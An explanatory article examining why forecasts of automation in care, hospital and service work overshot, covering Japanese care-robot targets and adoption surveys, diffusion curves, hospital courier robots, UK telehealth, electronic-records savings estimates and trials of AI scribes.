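# Why forecasts of automation in care and service work have overshot

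## What counts as a forecast of automation, and how can it be judged?

Automation in care and service work means using robots, sensors and software for tasks that people do in care homes, hospitals, shops, restaurants, hotels and call centres. For decades, ministries, researchers, consultancies and companies have forecast how much of this work machines would take over, and by when. Many of those dates have passed. In most of the well-documented cases, fewer workplaces had the machines than forecasters expected, and the effect on jobs was smaller still. A forecast overshoots if its figure for machines or lost jobs is too high, or its date is too early.

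Care workers help people who cannot get through the day alone, mainly with washing, eating and moving about. According to Boulhol, writing for the OECD, personal carers make up 78% of the long-term care workforce and nurses the rest. *サービスロボットの市場発展および産業の成長に関する調査研究委員会* (2021), from the Economic Research Institute of the Japan Society for the Promotion of Machine Industry, describes a typical morning in a Japanese care home. From 6.30, staff wake the residents, help them dress and wash, check their vital signs, take them to the toilet and change incontinence pads. By 8.00 they are helping residents eat breakfast, watching how they eat and giving out medicines. Staff in shops, restaurants, hotels and call centres similarly combine handling stock, plates or bookings with serving customers who each want something slightly different.

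Forecasters took an interest in this work because populations are ageing and employers cannot find enough staff, so a machine that could do even part of a carer's shift would be very valuable. The OECD, in *Long-term care workers*, counted an average of 5 care workers per 100 people aged 65 and over in both 2013 and 2023, although demand had risen. It blames this on low wages, physical and mental strain, insecure contracts and low recognition. Japan had about 2.15 million care workers in 2022 and will need about 2.72 million in 2040, according to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *介護テクノロジーに係る施策の動向について* (2026), a slide deck on care-technology policy. The WHO, in *Health workforce strategy & global governance processes*, expects a worldwide shortage of 11 million health workers by 2030, a million more than it projected in 2022.

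### Forecasts, targets and potential estimates

A forecast is a statement that something will happen by a stated date, so anyone can check it when that date arrives. Much of what people remember as failed forecasting does not fit this definition.

A government target is a level the government wants to reach by a certain date, whether or not it expects to. The Japanese ministry wants the share of care providers with care robots or information technology to rise from 29% in 2023 to 50% in 2026 and 90% in 2029. If the share is 70% in 2029, the policy will have fallen short, but no one's prediction will necessarily have been wrong. A market analyst who copies the 90% into a sales projection, however, has made a forecast and should be held accountable for it.

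A potential estimate is a claim about how much work machines could technically do, not how much they will do. Exposure scores, which rate how far a technology could do or speed up an occupation's tasks, are also potential estimates. In 2021, the machine-industry institute made a small potential estimate of its own by showing robot developers a care home's daily schedule and asking which tasks a robot could take over. Eleven replied, which the institute acknowledges is too few for statistics. They mentioned escorting residents around the building ten times, night rounds six times, and serving and clearing meals four times. One developer saw no task that a robot could safely take over.

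The most popular answer rested partly on a misunderstanding. The developers pictured a machine that moves a resident comfortably from one room to another. Care staff use the same term for helping a resident walk with whatever strength they still have, because preserving that strength is a purpose of the care. So an estimate of automation potential can be wrong even about what could be automated, if the person making it has misunderstood the task.

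Estimates of automation potential also change when people retell them. Suppose a research team finds that care assistants spend 40% of their hours on tasks that a machine in some laboratory can do. The team writes that machines could do 40% of the hours. The press office shortens this to "40% of care work could be automated", and a newspaper then reports that robots will replace four in ten care workers by 2035. The newspaper has changed "could" to "will" and hours to people, and has added a date that the team never proposed. If the care assistants are still at work in 2035, critics will blame the researchers for the newspaper's forecast.

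### From a demonstration to a smaller workforce

A machine that works in a demonstration, such as a robot that lifts a resident from bed to wheelchair, is still several steps away from reducing the number of people a care home employs. A forecast can fail at any of those steps.

1. Capability in a demonstration. Engineers choose the room, the bed and a cooperative volunteer, and the robot lifts.
2. Capability in ordinary conditions. The resident is in pain, or frightened, or twists halfway, and there is a bedside table in the way.
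3. A product on sale. A company has to manufacture the robot, price it, insure it and repair it.
4. Purchase. A care home has to want it more than whatever else the money would buy.
5. Regular use. Staff have to fetch it on a busy morning when lifting by hand looks quicker.
6. Hours saved. The time the robot saves has to exceed the time staff spend moving, charging and cleaning it.
7. Fewer people employed. The manager has to turn the saved hours into fewer posts.

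Adoption is the share of workplaces or workers that have a technology. It belongs to the fourth step, and regular use must be counted separately. Displacement is the last step, when less human labour is employed for some work because machines now do it.

Many machines never sell widely, and others are bought and used but rarely reduce staffing. The machine-industry institute observed that, outside a few fields, makers of service robots had shown many prototypes and started selling some without a large market forming, and many of the businesses closed. In late 2025 the Japanese ministry surveyed care providers about the equipment they had bought, and published the results in *介護現場における生産性の向上等を通じた働きやすい職場環境づくりに資する調査研究事業* (2026). Of the providers that had bought lifting and transfer aids, 18.7% no longer used them. By contrast, nearly 98% of those that had bought sensors to monitor residents in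 bed still used them. Of those users, 35.8% had cut the frequency of night rounds, but only 3.3% had cut the number of staff on duty at night. The sample leaned towards providers that claim extra fees for using technology, so the share of all sensor users that cut night staff may well be lower.

The people promoting the machines do not always want them to reduce staff. In trials at 38 homes, monitoring sensors saved each night worker an average of 17 minutes on direct care and rounds. The ministry hopes that providers will use time saved in such ways to reduce overtime and to give workers more leave, more training and more time for direct care. A forecast that the sensors would cut jobs would then be wrong even if they worked as well as their makers promised.

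An example with invented figures shows how much the later steps matter. Suppose half of all care homes buy a machine, four-fifths of the buyers use it regularly, it saves those users 5% of staff hours, and managers cut posts equal to a quarter of the saved hours. Employment then falls by 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.25, or 0.5%. A forecaster who predicted the purchases correctly but assumed that every buyer would cut a tenth of its staff would have predicted a fall of 5%, which is ten times too large.

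A forecast can be unlikely to come true even when each step it depends on is likely, because the chances multiply. Six transitions separate the demonstration from the smaller workforce. If each has an 80% chance of happening once the previous one has, the chance that all six happen is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26%.

### What a fair check needs

A forecast has to be specific to be checked fairly, starting with its date, and this applies to sceptics as much as to enthusiasts. Lis, also writing for the OECD, judges that digital technology is unlikely to replace care workers entirely in their core tasks. That may well be right, but it gives no year, and because of the word "entirely", machines could replace nine-tenths of a country's carers without contradicting it.

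The outcome also has to be measurable, and the measurements have to stay consistent. Figures for service robots often change. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, publishes the only broad worldwide figures, and the machine-industry institute compared two of its annual editions. The 2019 edition put 2018 sales of logistics robots at $3.66 billion, while the 2020 edition put them at $0.90 billion. The figure for medical robots rose from $2.81 billion to $4.11 billion. A forecast for 2018 could therefore have been badly wrong or nearly right, depending on which edition was used to check it.

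The main difficulty in this field is that "robot" has no settled meaning. The Japanese ministry defines it as a machine that senses, judges and moves, but the institute noticed that some products the ministry presented as care robots did not meet that definition. The official list of equipment has also grown, from five fields and eight items of "robot technology" in the ministry's *「ロボット技術の介護利用における重点分野」を改訂しました* (2014) to nine fields and 16 items in 2024. *Priority Fields in the Use of Robot Technology for Long-term Care Revised* (2024), from Japan's economy ministry, METI, announced that the government had dropped "robot" from the list's title. The official category is now "care technology", which includes lifting machines, bed sensors and record-keeping software.

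The change was reasonable, because software that saves staff an hour of copying may help a care home more than a robot that lifts. But it badly distorts comparisons over time. The full report of the ministry's 2025 survey shows by how much, since the same 4,502 providers answered for every type of device.

| What counts as adoption | Share of providers |
|---|---|
| Transfer aids | 9.9% |
| Monitoring sensors | 28.1% |
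| Record-keeping and other work-support software | 46.0% |
| Any listed device, wearable sensor or staff communication tool | 61.8% |

Someone who predicted in 2015 that most care providers would have care robots by 2025 could claim to be right based on the last row, but would be wrong based on the first. Fukuoka Prefecture's *介護ロボット・ＩＣＴの導入状況に関するアンケート調査結果* found a similar spread among 1,386 local providers in late 2025. About 28% had fully or partly introduced care robots, while 73.8% had either care robots or information technology. Only 17% of the providers approached replied, so neither figure is strong evidence about the prefecture as a whole. A critic could also make almost any forecast look foolish by counting only humanoid machines. A fair assessment uses the definition the forecaster had in mind when the forecast appeared or, if that can't be recovered, gives the result under both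 a narrow and a wide definition.

Even with the definition fixed, the adoption rate depends on which providers are counted. In the ministry's survey, 90.5% of special nursing homes, the main type of public-interest care home in Japan, had at least one device from the widest category, compared with 38.5% of providers that send carers to people's own homes. A provider also counts as an adopter however few devices it has. Only 32.9% of those that had bought monitoring sensors had enough to watch every resident. The share of providers, the share of residents and the share of working hours are different quantities, so forecasters need to specify which one they are predicting.

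The target of 50% by 2026 is a good test of these rules. The Cabinet Secretariat's *介護分野におけるＫＰＩ* specifies that officials will measure progress from providers' claims for a wage supplement. The survey's 61.8% is above the target, but it comes from a different count, with a 35% response rate. The two counts may agree, but the survey alone doesn't show that the target has been met early.

### Wrong direction, wrong size, wrong date

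Judging a failed forecast includes working out whether it got the direction, size or date wrong. Suppose someone predicted that half of all care homes would use lifting robots by 2020. If use fell, the forecaster had the direction wrong. If use rose but levelled off at a tenth of homes, the direction was right but the size was wrong. If half of homes had the robots by 2032, only the date was wrong. The last two cases can look identical in 2020, and it takes years of further data to tell them apart.

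Whether a forecast got the direction of change right is harder to judge for jobs than for machines. The number of care workers can rise even as machines reduce the labour each resident needs, because there are more residents. Counting workers would then miss the automation. A ratio such as the OECD's 5 workers per 100 older people is a better guide, but a shortage of recruits will also hold it down.

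Dates go wrong so easily because of the way new technology spreads, a process that economists and sociologists call diffusion. A plot of adoption against time often looks like a stretched letter S. At first a few enthusiasts buy, and the line is nearly flat. Then others see the thing working, prices fall, suppliers learn, and the line climbs steeply. Finally nearly everyone who wants it has it, and the line flattens again. The usual formula is the logistic curve,

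A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where A(t) is the share of adopters at time t, K is the ceiling, r is the speed and m is the year in which adoption reaches half the ceiling. A mistake about K is a mistake of size. A mistake about r or m is mostly one of timing.

The ceiling is very hard to estimate from the early years of adoption. Suppose two technologies both start at 1% of workplaces with r at 0.4 a year, but one has a ceiling of 90% and the other 20%. After three years they stand at 3.2% and 3.0%, a difference too small for any survey of care homes to pick up. After fifteen years they stand at 74% and 19%. A forecaster who has only the first three years of data must get the ceiling from somewhere else, and it is tempting to use an estimate of potential. Many products never grow beyond the early, flat part of the curve.

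A slow start can also lead people to dismiss a system that later spreads. Japan has an online system through which care managers and care providers exchange care plans that they used to send by fax or post. The ministry recorded adoption of 4.8% at the end of January 2025, 5.3% in May, 10.2% in December and 45.1% at the end of May 2026. The government had made the system free to use and then made joining it a condition for a subsidy, so imitation had little to do with the increase. The percentages count valid licences, so they measure the purchase step, not how many providers exchange plans through the system every month.

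## What happened to the care robots that Japan expected?

In 2008 the Machine Industry Memorial Foundation, a Japanese research body, estimated that robots could do the work of 3.52 million people by 2025, including about 970,000 in medical and nursing care. Japan had 2.126 million care workers in October 2023, according to *介護テクノロジーに係る市場動向調査* (PwC Consulting, 2026), a market study that the health ministry subsidised. The foundation's care figure is almost half that number, although it includes some hospital work. The foundation was estimating what robots could do, not predicting how many would be used, so a count of robots cannot refute the estimate. But little of that potential had been realised by 2025. That autumn, only 15.8% of Japan's residential and overnight care services had any equipment for helping a resident move between bed and chair.

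Officials expressed their hopes for care robots mainly as sales figures. In 2010 the economy ministry (METI) and the government's technology-development agency (NEDO) projected that annual sales of care and welfare robots would grow from about 17 billion yen in 2015 to about 400 billion in 2035. The government's 2015 Robot Strategy set a target of 50 billion yen for the care-robot market in 2020.

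### A market made mostly of software

PwC put sales of care technology in the 2024 financial year at 79.6 billion yen. This was well above the 2020 target, but only because it included 42.2 billion yen from work-support systems, chiefly software for keeping care records, which the government did not add to its list of priority equipment until 2017. The eight kinds of equipment on the list when the Robot Strategy appeared brought in about 36 billion yen, still more than a quarter short of the target four years after the deadline.

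Even the figure of 36 billion yen overstates sales of care robots. Bathing equipment accounts for 15.4 billion, and PwC's category includes mechanical baths, which few people would call robots. Most of the rest is monitoring sensors. Machines that help with lifting, walking and using the toilet, which most people imagine when they hear "care robot", had total sales of about 3.4 billion yen, or 4% of the whole market.

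These figures are rough. PwC sent questionnaires to 163 companies, and 49 answered. It filled some gaps from interviews and published material, and left out products for which it found no sales figures. The true totals are probably higher, but the missing products would have to raise the narrow figure by nearly 40% for it to reach 50 billion.

The projection of 400 billion yen in sales by 2035 already looks too high. Sales would have to grow by about 16% a year from 2024 to reach it, even if software is counted, while PwC expects them to grow by 9.5% a year up to 2030.

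METI also paid companies to develop the machines, supporting 93 projects between the 2013 and 2017 financial years with the aim of having 50 new models on sale by the end of that period. *ロボット介護機器開発・導入促進事業* (2020), METI's evaluation of the programme, counts 32. Eleven of these were variants of another model on the list, two were only on trial sale, and four reached the market after the deadline. The outside experts on the evaluation panel thought 50 had been a high target, since two models for each of the 13 types of equipment would have made only 26.

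The same programme had a second target, for the number of machines installed in hospitals and care homes. METI had planned for 10, and by March 2019 there were more than 9,400, including 2,950 toileting aids, 2,610 monitors and 2,280 transfer aids. The programme far exceeded this target, but a target of 10 machines over five years was so low for a national programme that it is little evidence of what anyone expected. Installation also didn't guarantee use, and the panel noted that some care providers were not using robots that had reached the market.

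In the successor programme, which ran from 2018 to 2020, METI aimed to have seven products in practical use by March 2021 and got two. *ロボット介護機器開発・標準化事業* (2022), its evaluation of the programme, attributes the shortfall to development time: most such machines need five or six years, and METI expected a total of nine to be in use by March 2023. However, four of the 19 projects had already stopped, so some products were not just delayed but would never be completed.

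| Year | Statement | Kind | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Robots could do the work of 3.52 million people by 2025, about 970,000 of them in medical and nursing care | Potential estimate | 15.8% of residential and overnight services had transfer aids in 2025 |
| 2010 | Sales of care and welfare robots will reach about 400 billion yen in 2035 | Forecast | About 80 billion in 2024 with software, and 36 billion for the equipment on the 2014 list |
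| 2013 | 50 new models on sale by March 2018 | Target | 32, four of them late |
| 2013 | 10 machines installed by March 2018 | Target | More than 9,400 by March 2019 |
| 2015 | A care-robot market of 50 billion yen in 2020 | Target | About 36 billion in 2024 for the equipment on the list in 2015 |
| 2018 | Seven products in practical use by March 2021 | Target | Two |

Only one of the six statements is strictly a forecast, and its date has not yet come. So the Japanese record is mainly of governments and companies missing their goals. That is weaker evidence of bad forecasting than it first appears, though officials presumably thought their targets were achievable when they set them.

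### What care providers had bought by 2025

The health ministry's survey of September to November 2025 is the best source for how many care homes have a machine, which sales figures can't show. The ministry approached 19,606 providers of 22 types of care service, and 6,875 (35.1%) answered. It chose 13,113 of the providers at random within each type of service, then added 6,493 that were claiming extra fees, most of them for using technology or for their night staffing, to study how those fees were working. The second group would have inflated the adoption rates, so the ministry calculated them from the first group alone.

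To take part in the survey, managers had to log in to a website, download a spreadsheet, fill it in and upload it, according to the full report. Providers that still did everything on paper were probably less likely to take part, so the true rates may be somewhat lower.

The table gives the rates for residential and overnight services, meaning care homes, group homes and places where older people stay for a few days at a time. The last column gives the rates PwC assumed when it projected the market for 2030.

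| Equipment | 2022 | 2025 | PwC's assumption for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record-keeping and other work-support systems | 10.2% | 56.4% | 95% |
| Monitoring sensors | 30.0% | 47.2% | 85% |
| Bathing aids | 11.1% | 26.2% | 60% |
| Transfer aids | 9.7% | 15.8% | 30% |
| Walking and mobility aids | | 4.4% | 12% |
| Communication devices | | 2.9% | 5% |
| Toileting aids | | 2.2% | 10% |

Adoption rose for every type of equipment with a figure for both years, which is evidence against the idea that Japan's care robots simply failed. A national survey for 2019 had found care robots of any kind in roughly 10% of care institutions. But the three surveys are not fully comparable, because the 2019 question was about robots and the 2025 survey covered the wider category of care technology. Work-support equipment now means any system that collects information from care work and uses it in providing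 care, including ordinary record-keeping software. The increase from 10.2% to 56.4% in three years is so steep that some of it probably comes from providers relabelling software they already had.

The published rate for bathing aids may also be unreliable. One care provider told PwC that it seemed too low, because the category was so poorly sorted that nobody could tell how common the equipment was. The growth in monitoring sensors, almost 6 percentage points a year, and in transfer aids, about 2 points, is more believable because these devices are easier to recognise.

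Adoption of work-support systems cannot keep growing at its recent pace, which would take it past 100% in 2028. At the 2022–2025 pace of growth for each technology, 76% of residential and overnight services would have sensors in 2030, 51% would have bathing aids and 26% would have transfer aids. PwC assumed higher shares of 85%, 60% and 30%. The differences are modest, and adoption may speed up, but if it does not, a market forecast based on PwC's assumptions will be too high.

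Sensors have also spread only in places where people sleep. In 2025, just 3.1% of home-visit services and 2.5% of day centres had them, whereas 29.2% and 36.7% respectively had work-support systems. The technology that has spread is therefore a device that care homes buy to check on sleeping residents instead of sending someone to look.

### What became of the famous robots

The robots that made Japan's reputation in this field account for very little of this adoption. RIKEN, a state research institute, demonstrated RIBA in 2009 and its successor Robear in 2015. Both were large, bear-faced machines that lifted a person in their arms. Photographs of them appeared worldwide, but they remained research machines and never went on sale, so care homes never had the chance to reject them.

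SoftBank's talking humanoid robot, Pepper, went on sale, although it had not been designed for care. SoftBank stopped making it in 2020. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry had funded a project to let Pepper talk with older people, both by itself and under remote control, and still listed that work as "in development" in 2022.

Paro, a robot seal that responds to stroking, has been on sale since 2005 and is still used in dementia care, but on a small scale. The market for communication devices as a whole has also stayed small. PwC put sales at about 380 million yen in 2024, including some to customers outside care, and expects the market to stagnate unless something new appears. The industry associations PwC interviewed thought such robots were comforting, but had little numerical evidence that they were worth the cost.

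The HAL suit, made by Cyberdyne, got further. Sensors on the skin detect the electrical signals that the nervous system sends to the wearer's muscles, and motors add force to the movement. METI subsidised a version worn round the waist to protect carers' backs. According to METI's list of finished products, it went on sale in March 2015, and a second version for older people followed that November. A lighter HAL, worn like clothing to help people walk, received support in all three years of the later programme and was still in development when the programme ended. Sales of wearable transfer aids from all makers totalled 672 million yen in 2024, and PwC found that some companies had left the business or sold it.

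Even enthusiasts have had mixed experiences with such suits. One care provider told PwC that it had stopped using a wearable robot after about three months because staff had to share it. Another bought a cheap type called the Muscle Suit and lent it to 50 night workers, who liked it, partly because it was machine washable. Non-wearable transfer aids are also far simpler than Robear. FUJI's Hug supports a resident from the front while they get up, and Panasonic's Resyone is a bed with a section that detaches to become a wheelchair. Sales of non-wearable aids are also small, at about 950 million yen in 2024.

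### Why sensors and software spread

METI gave two reasons why care homes wanted monitors and work-support systems. The first was that staff do not have to operate a complicated machine. A sensor under a mattress, for example, works without anybody lifting, steering or strapping on anything. The second was that managers can measure the time saved by timing the work before and after, even though the saving is only a few minutes per shift.

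A machine that supports a person's body faces much harder physical demands than a sensor does. METI funded eight projects to build a robot that would help older people walk around indoors, but none led to a product in the first programme. To work inside a Japanese home, the robot had to be narrow enough to turn in a small room and light enough to push, but a narrow, light machine tips over easily. It also had to help people stand up, which involves shifting their centre of gravity forward as well as raising them. A walking aid that misjudges a resident's balance can cause a broken hip, whereas a sensor error sends someone to check on a resident unnecessarily.

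Companies responded to these difficulties by building other kinds of devices. When METI designed the 2018–2020 programme, it expected many of the projects to be robots for moving people, and wanted three companies to obtain certification under ISO 13482, the international safety standard for robots that work close to people, but none did. About 80% of the projects it funded were monitors, work-support systems and communication devices, which had little need for the certificate. The same subsidy was available for walking and toileting aids, but most developers did not apply for it.

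The products now on sale reflect those choices. PwC counted 47 companies selling monitors for care homes and 32 selling work-support systems, but only eight selling wearable transfer aids and one selling a machine that helps people undress and sit down on a toilet. The associations it interviewed said that start-ups can easily enter the monitoring business, but that few have the expertise to make lifting equipment.

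Lack of interest among carers is a poor explanation for the difference. In the ministry's survey, 49.2% of the providers using transfer or mobility aids said that care staff had proposed buying them, compared with 33.9% for monitors. Similar shares, 43.7% and 40.4%, said that the availability of a subsidy had prompted the purchase. Only 126 providers answered the questions about transfer and mobility aids, and all of them had bought one, so the figures do not show what other care homes think. But providers interviewed by PwC also showed interest, saying that toileting and bathing were still the hardest work and that they would welcome a machine for either. One had tried several toileting devices without finding one to adopt, and another had nowhere to store and maintain them.

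Monitors and transfer aids do differ in the benefits that buyers notice. Of the providers that had bought monitors, 66.8% said that work had become more efficient, compared with only 38.8% of those with transfer aids. But 83.9% of providers with transfer aids said that the aids had reduced physical or mental strain on staff. Buyers seem to value the aids for protecting carers' backs. That is a good reason to own one, but it gives a busy carer little reason to fetch it when the resident is light and another is already calling. It also makes transfer aids unlikely to reduce the number of carers, even if every care home in the country bought one.

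Bathing aids are an exception. They touch residents and cost far more than sensors, yet about a quarter of residential and overnight services have them, and almost three-quarters of those services reported more efficient work. Apart from the loose definition of these aids, the likely explanation is that bathing takes place in one room at set times. Staff bring residents to the machine instead of fetching it, and one installation can serve the whole building. This suggests that physical contact does not rule out adoption, and that a machine has a better chance where the work can be arranged around it.

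Software faced fewer obstacles, and government grants shifted towards it. According to the health ministry, prefectures supported 1,813 purchases under the care robot scheme and 195 under the information technology scheme in the 2019 financial year. Two years later, the numbers were 2,720 and 5,371. The grants were at least following what providers were willing to buy, though how far they caused adoption is a separate question.

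### More work than workers

None of this equipment has removed Japan's need for carers. The number of care workers fell slightly, from about 2.15 million in October 2022 to 2.126 million in October 2023, but the decline is not evidence that machines were replacing them. Prefectures estimate that they will need about 2.40 million in 2026, which would have required adding more than 90,000 a year from 2023. For 2040 they estimate 2.72 million, almost 600,000 more than in 2023.

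The Japanese government wants to use technology to close the gap. It aims for adoption rates of 50% in 2026 and 90% in 2029, and for a 20% cut in working time by 2040.

Japan appeared close to the 50% target in autumn 2025. About 49% of providers in the 2025 survey had at least one device of some kind when each type of service is weighted by its actual number of providers, or 53% excluding offices that plan care but do not deliver it. The unweighted average, 61.8%, gives too much weight to large care homes because the ministry sampled each type of service separately. Special nursing homes supplied 11% of the answers but are only 4% of providers. Officials will judge the target by a different count.

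The 90% target is much harder. Excluding planning offices, about a fifth of providers send carers to people's homes, and only 38.5% of these home-visit services had any device. If every other provider bought one but adoption among home-visit services didn't change, overall adoption would reach only 87%. The target therefore depends on small businesses whose staff work in other people's homes, where sensors are still rare. These businesses are most likely to adopt software. If they do, Japan could come close to its 2029 adoption target with very few more robots than it has today.

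The target for working time matters most for jobs. If carers could do the same work in 20% less time, the number needed in 2040 would fall from 2.72 million to about 2.18 million, close to the number Japan already has. That would happen only if carers spent all the saved time looking after more people, but the ministry has promised some of it to staff and to their current residents. For its main types of care home, the government wants a larger efficiency gain of 33.2% by 2040, which it will measure by changes in staffing. The equipment that has spread so far saves minutes per shift, while a 20% reduction would require saving more than an hour and a half in an eight-hour day.

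## Did predictions for hospitals and home health care hold up?

As in Japan, well-known people and institutions in the United States, Britain and Canada predicted that machines would relieve health and care staff, both in hospitals and in patients' homes. Enough time has passed to judge most of these predictions. The technology often worked, and some of it spread quickly, but it mostly did not bring the predicted savings in money and staff.

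### The hospital courier and the household robot

Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot, the Unimate, moved into health care in 1984. He founded the company that became HelpMate Robotics, which, according to Electronic Design, aimed to give robots the senses to work alongside people. Its main product, the HelpMate, was a 270-kilogram courier that drove itself along hospital corridors. Danbury Hospital in Connecticut tested it in 1991. *Automatic couriers revolutionize material transport at U.S. hospitals* (1998) describes how the hospital's two machines, Reggie and Rosie, took meal trays to the nurses' stations by day and moved items for central supply at night.

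The HelpMate worked in ordinary conditions and was on sale, but few hospitals bought it. By October 1998, 80 hospitals were using it. A few years later, more than 100 were, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine. The United States has about 6,000 hospitals, so fewer than 2% had one almost two decades after Engelberger founded the company.

Today's hospital delivery robots still move things between departments and leave patient care to staff. Aethon's TUG hauls carts of meals, linen and medicines, and Diligent Robotics' Moxi carries samples and supplies and has an arm that can press lift buttons. Even in 1998, the case for the HelpMate was that it let staff concentrate on their main work, not that hospitals could employ fewer of them.

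Engelberger expected far more from robots in the home. In *A day in the life of Isaac* (2000), he argued that existing technology was sufficient for a household robot that could do a wide range of chores and give an elderly or disabled person care and companionship around the clock. He told *Electronic Design* that such a robot would adapt to its owner's way of life, whereas his own parents had gone through three live-in helpers before finding a fourth who suited them.

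This was a claim about capability, and it gave no date for when people could buy the robot. But if existing technology had been sufficient, a company should have been able to build one within a few years. Nine years after Engelberger set out his ideas, The Robot Report, a trade news site, found that they were still being developed in research laboratories. The products that had emerged mostly did one thing each and were not meant for homes, and none came from the companies he had mentioned. The household robot had failed at a much earlier stage than the courier, since families had nothing to buy. A courier robot follows a mapped route with a load that someone else has packed, so building one does little to solve the problem of cooking a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen.

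### Monitoring patients in their own homes

The British government had a more modest plan for helping people at home. With telehealth, patients with long-term illnesses measure their own blood pressure, weight or blood oxygen, and the equipment sends the readings to a nurse. The Department of Health set up a trial called the Whole System Demonstrator to test whether this was worth doing. Ward's *BMJ study casts doubt on value of telehealth* reports that the trial covered 3,230 patients with conditions such as heart failure and chronic lung disease, and used data from May 2008 to December 2009.

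In December 2011 the department published encouraging early results on deaths and emergency admissions. The department and industry then launched "3 million lives", a plan to bring telehealth and telecare to three million people within five years. Telecare includes home alarms and sensors, so the target did not require medical monitoring for all three million. Ministers set the target before researchers had published the trial's cost-effectiveness results.

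Those results came in March 2013, when Henderson (2013) reported that adding telehealth to usual care cost £92,000 per quality-adjusted life year gained (equal to one year in full health). The health service's usual limit was £30,000, and telehealth had only an 11% chance of being cost-effective at that limit.

*Cost effectiveness of telehealth for patients with long term conditions* (2013) reports in a corrected table that average costs, adjusted for differences between the groups, were £6,511 per patient with telehealth and £5,401 without. For the extra £1,110, telehealth patients gained an average of 0.012 of a quality-adjusted life year, or about four days in full health. The comparison covered 965 patients, less than a third of those in the trial, and the margin of error was wide enough that the true health gain could have been zero or several times larger.

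The monitoring equipment worked, but at the prices and scale of the time, the health service had little financial reason to buy it. In Henderson's most optimistic scenario, with equipment 80% cheaper and the service running at full capacity, the cost fell to about £12,000 per quality-adjusted life year, well within the limit. But the government had announced a plan for millions of people when the service was not yet cheap enough. In 2014, three years before the target was due, NHS England replaced "3 million lives" with a broader programme for technology in care.

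### The savings from electronic records

American hospitals and doctors did buy electronic health records, but researchers have struggled to find the predicted savings. In 2005, about 20–25% of hospitals and 10–15% of physician practices used such systems, according to Health Imaging. That year, Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues at RAND, a non-profit research institute, estimated in *Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care?* that the country could save more than $81 billion a year if nearly all hospitals and practices used them. Savings would reach that level at the end of a 15-year period, or about 2020, according to Nextgov's *Rand pegs health IT savings at $81B a year* (2005).

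The researchers wrote that their figures were "not predictions of what will happen but of what could happen". Two RAND colleagues, Kellermann and Jones (2013), later quoted this passage in the researchers' defence. The team had extrapolated from limited evidence. As Hillestad told the Senate Finance Committee in 2008, the estimate assumed that 90% of providers adopted the systems, that the systems could exchange data, and that hospitals and surgeries reorganised their work around them.

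When the Commonwealth Fund (2005), a health research foundation, reported the study that September, it kept the main conditions but changed "could" to "would". It said that widespread and effective use of linked systems "would slice $162 billion a year" from national health spending. This higher figure appears to include benefits from better health, which the RAND team thought could double the savings.

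RAND was partly responsible for the confusion. In slides from the same week, *Can Information Technology Transform Health Care?*, Hillestad (2005) compared efficiency savings of about $77 billion a year with costs of about $10 billion and advised that "Government should act now". The study's funders included Cerner and GE Healthcare, which sold record systems. Nextgov noted that companion papers in the same issue of the journal *Health Affairs* questioned the findings.

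Congress voted large subsidies for electronic records in 2009, and by the mid-2010s nearly all American hospitals kept such records. But in 2013 Kellermann and Jones judged in *Health Affairs* that the quality and efficiency of care had improved only marginally, if at all. They blamed slow adoption, systems that were hard to use and could not exchange data, and providers' failure to reorganise their work. So even where hospitals had bought the systems, the later steps, from regular use to hours saved, had mostly not followed.

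Kellermann and Jones also pointed out that American health spending had risen from $2 trillion in 2005 to $2.8 trillion. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a saving of $81 billion would have been only about 4% of 2005 spending and a tenth of the increase. The full saving could have occurred without being visible in the total. Their reassessment also came only about halfway through the 15 years. It shows that the conditions for the savings had not been met by 2013, but not how much RAND's systems would have saved under those conditions.

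### Software that writes the notes

Electronic records also added a lot of typing to doctors' work. American physicians spend an average of 2.3 hours on documentation for every 8 hours of patient care, according to *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, April 2026). AI scribes are meant to reduce this time by recording the conversation between doctor and patient and drafting a note, which the doctor then checks and corrects.

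Expectations for AI scribes were high. TechTarget, a technology news publisher, mentions claims that they save physicians about an hour a day. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that the software cut documentation time by 69.1% in simulated consultations.

Researchers have since measured the savings in real clinics. Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned doctors in Los Angeles to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, its rival Nabla, or their usual methods. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, reported a Wisconsin trial in which clinicians started using the software in three randomly chosen waves. Rotenstein and colleagues compared users with non-users at five American health systems. Tan (2026), in *Impact of an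 Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, reported on consultations that observers timed in Singapore.

| Study | Design | Participants | Time saved on notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lukac and colleagues | Randomised | 238 doctors | Nabla: 23 seconds per note. DAX: no significant saving |
| Afshar and Baumann | Randomised | 66 clinicians | About 20 minutes per 8-hour day |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | Observational | 1,809 users, 6,772 non-users | 16 minutes per 8 hours of scheduled patient care |
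| Tan | Observational | 9 clinicians, 169 consultations | 0.8 minutes per consultation |

The figure for Nabla is the time saved by doctors who used it minus the time saved by doctors who had no new software. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, Nabla users cut their time by 41 seconds per note, while the other doctors cut theirs by 18 seconds over the same two months. Without a control group, the full 41 seconds would have looked like the software's effect.

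The savings were small partly because doctors often left the software off. In Los Angeles they used Nabla in 29.5% of visits and DAX in 33.5%. If Nabla's whole saving came from the visits in which doctors used it, it saved about 78 seconds in each of them. In the five-system study, clinicians who used a scribe in at least half of their visits saved more time, 27 minutes per 8 hours. But these clinicians had chosen to use it heavily, perhaps because it suited their work, so others might not save as much by using it more.

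Checking the drafts takes time too. The doctors in Los Angeles reported that notes "occasionally" contained clinically significant errors, most often omissions or wrong pronouns. Peek, Woodward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Does ambient voice technology in healthcare really save time?* that such checking could easily wipe out small gains. Users' impressions are a poor guide to whether it does. In the pilot described in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most users reported saving hours a week outside clinic time, but computer logs showed that the heaviest users saved an average of 13.6 minutes a day on notes.

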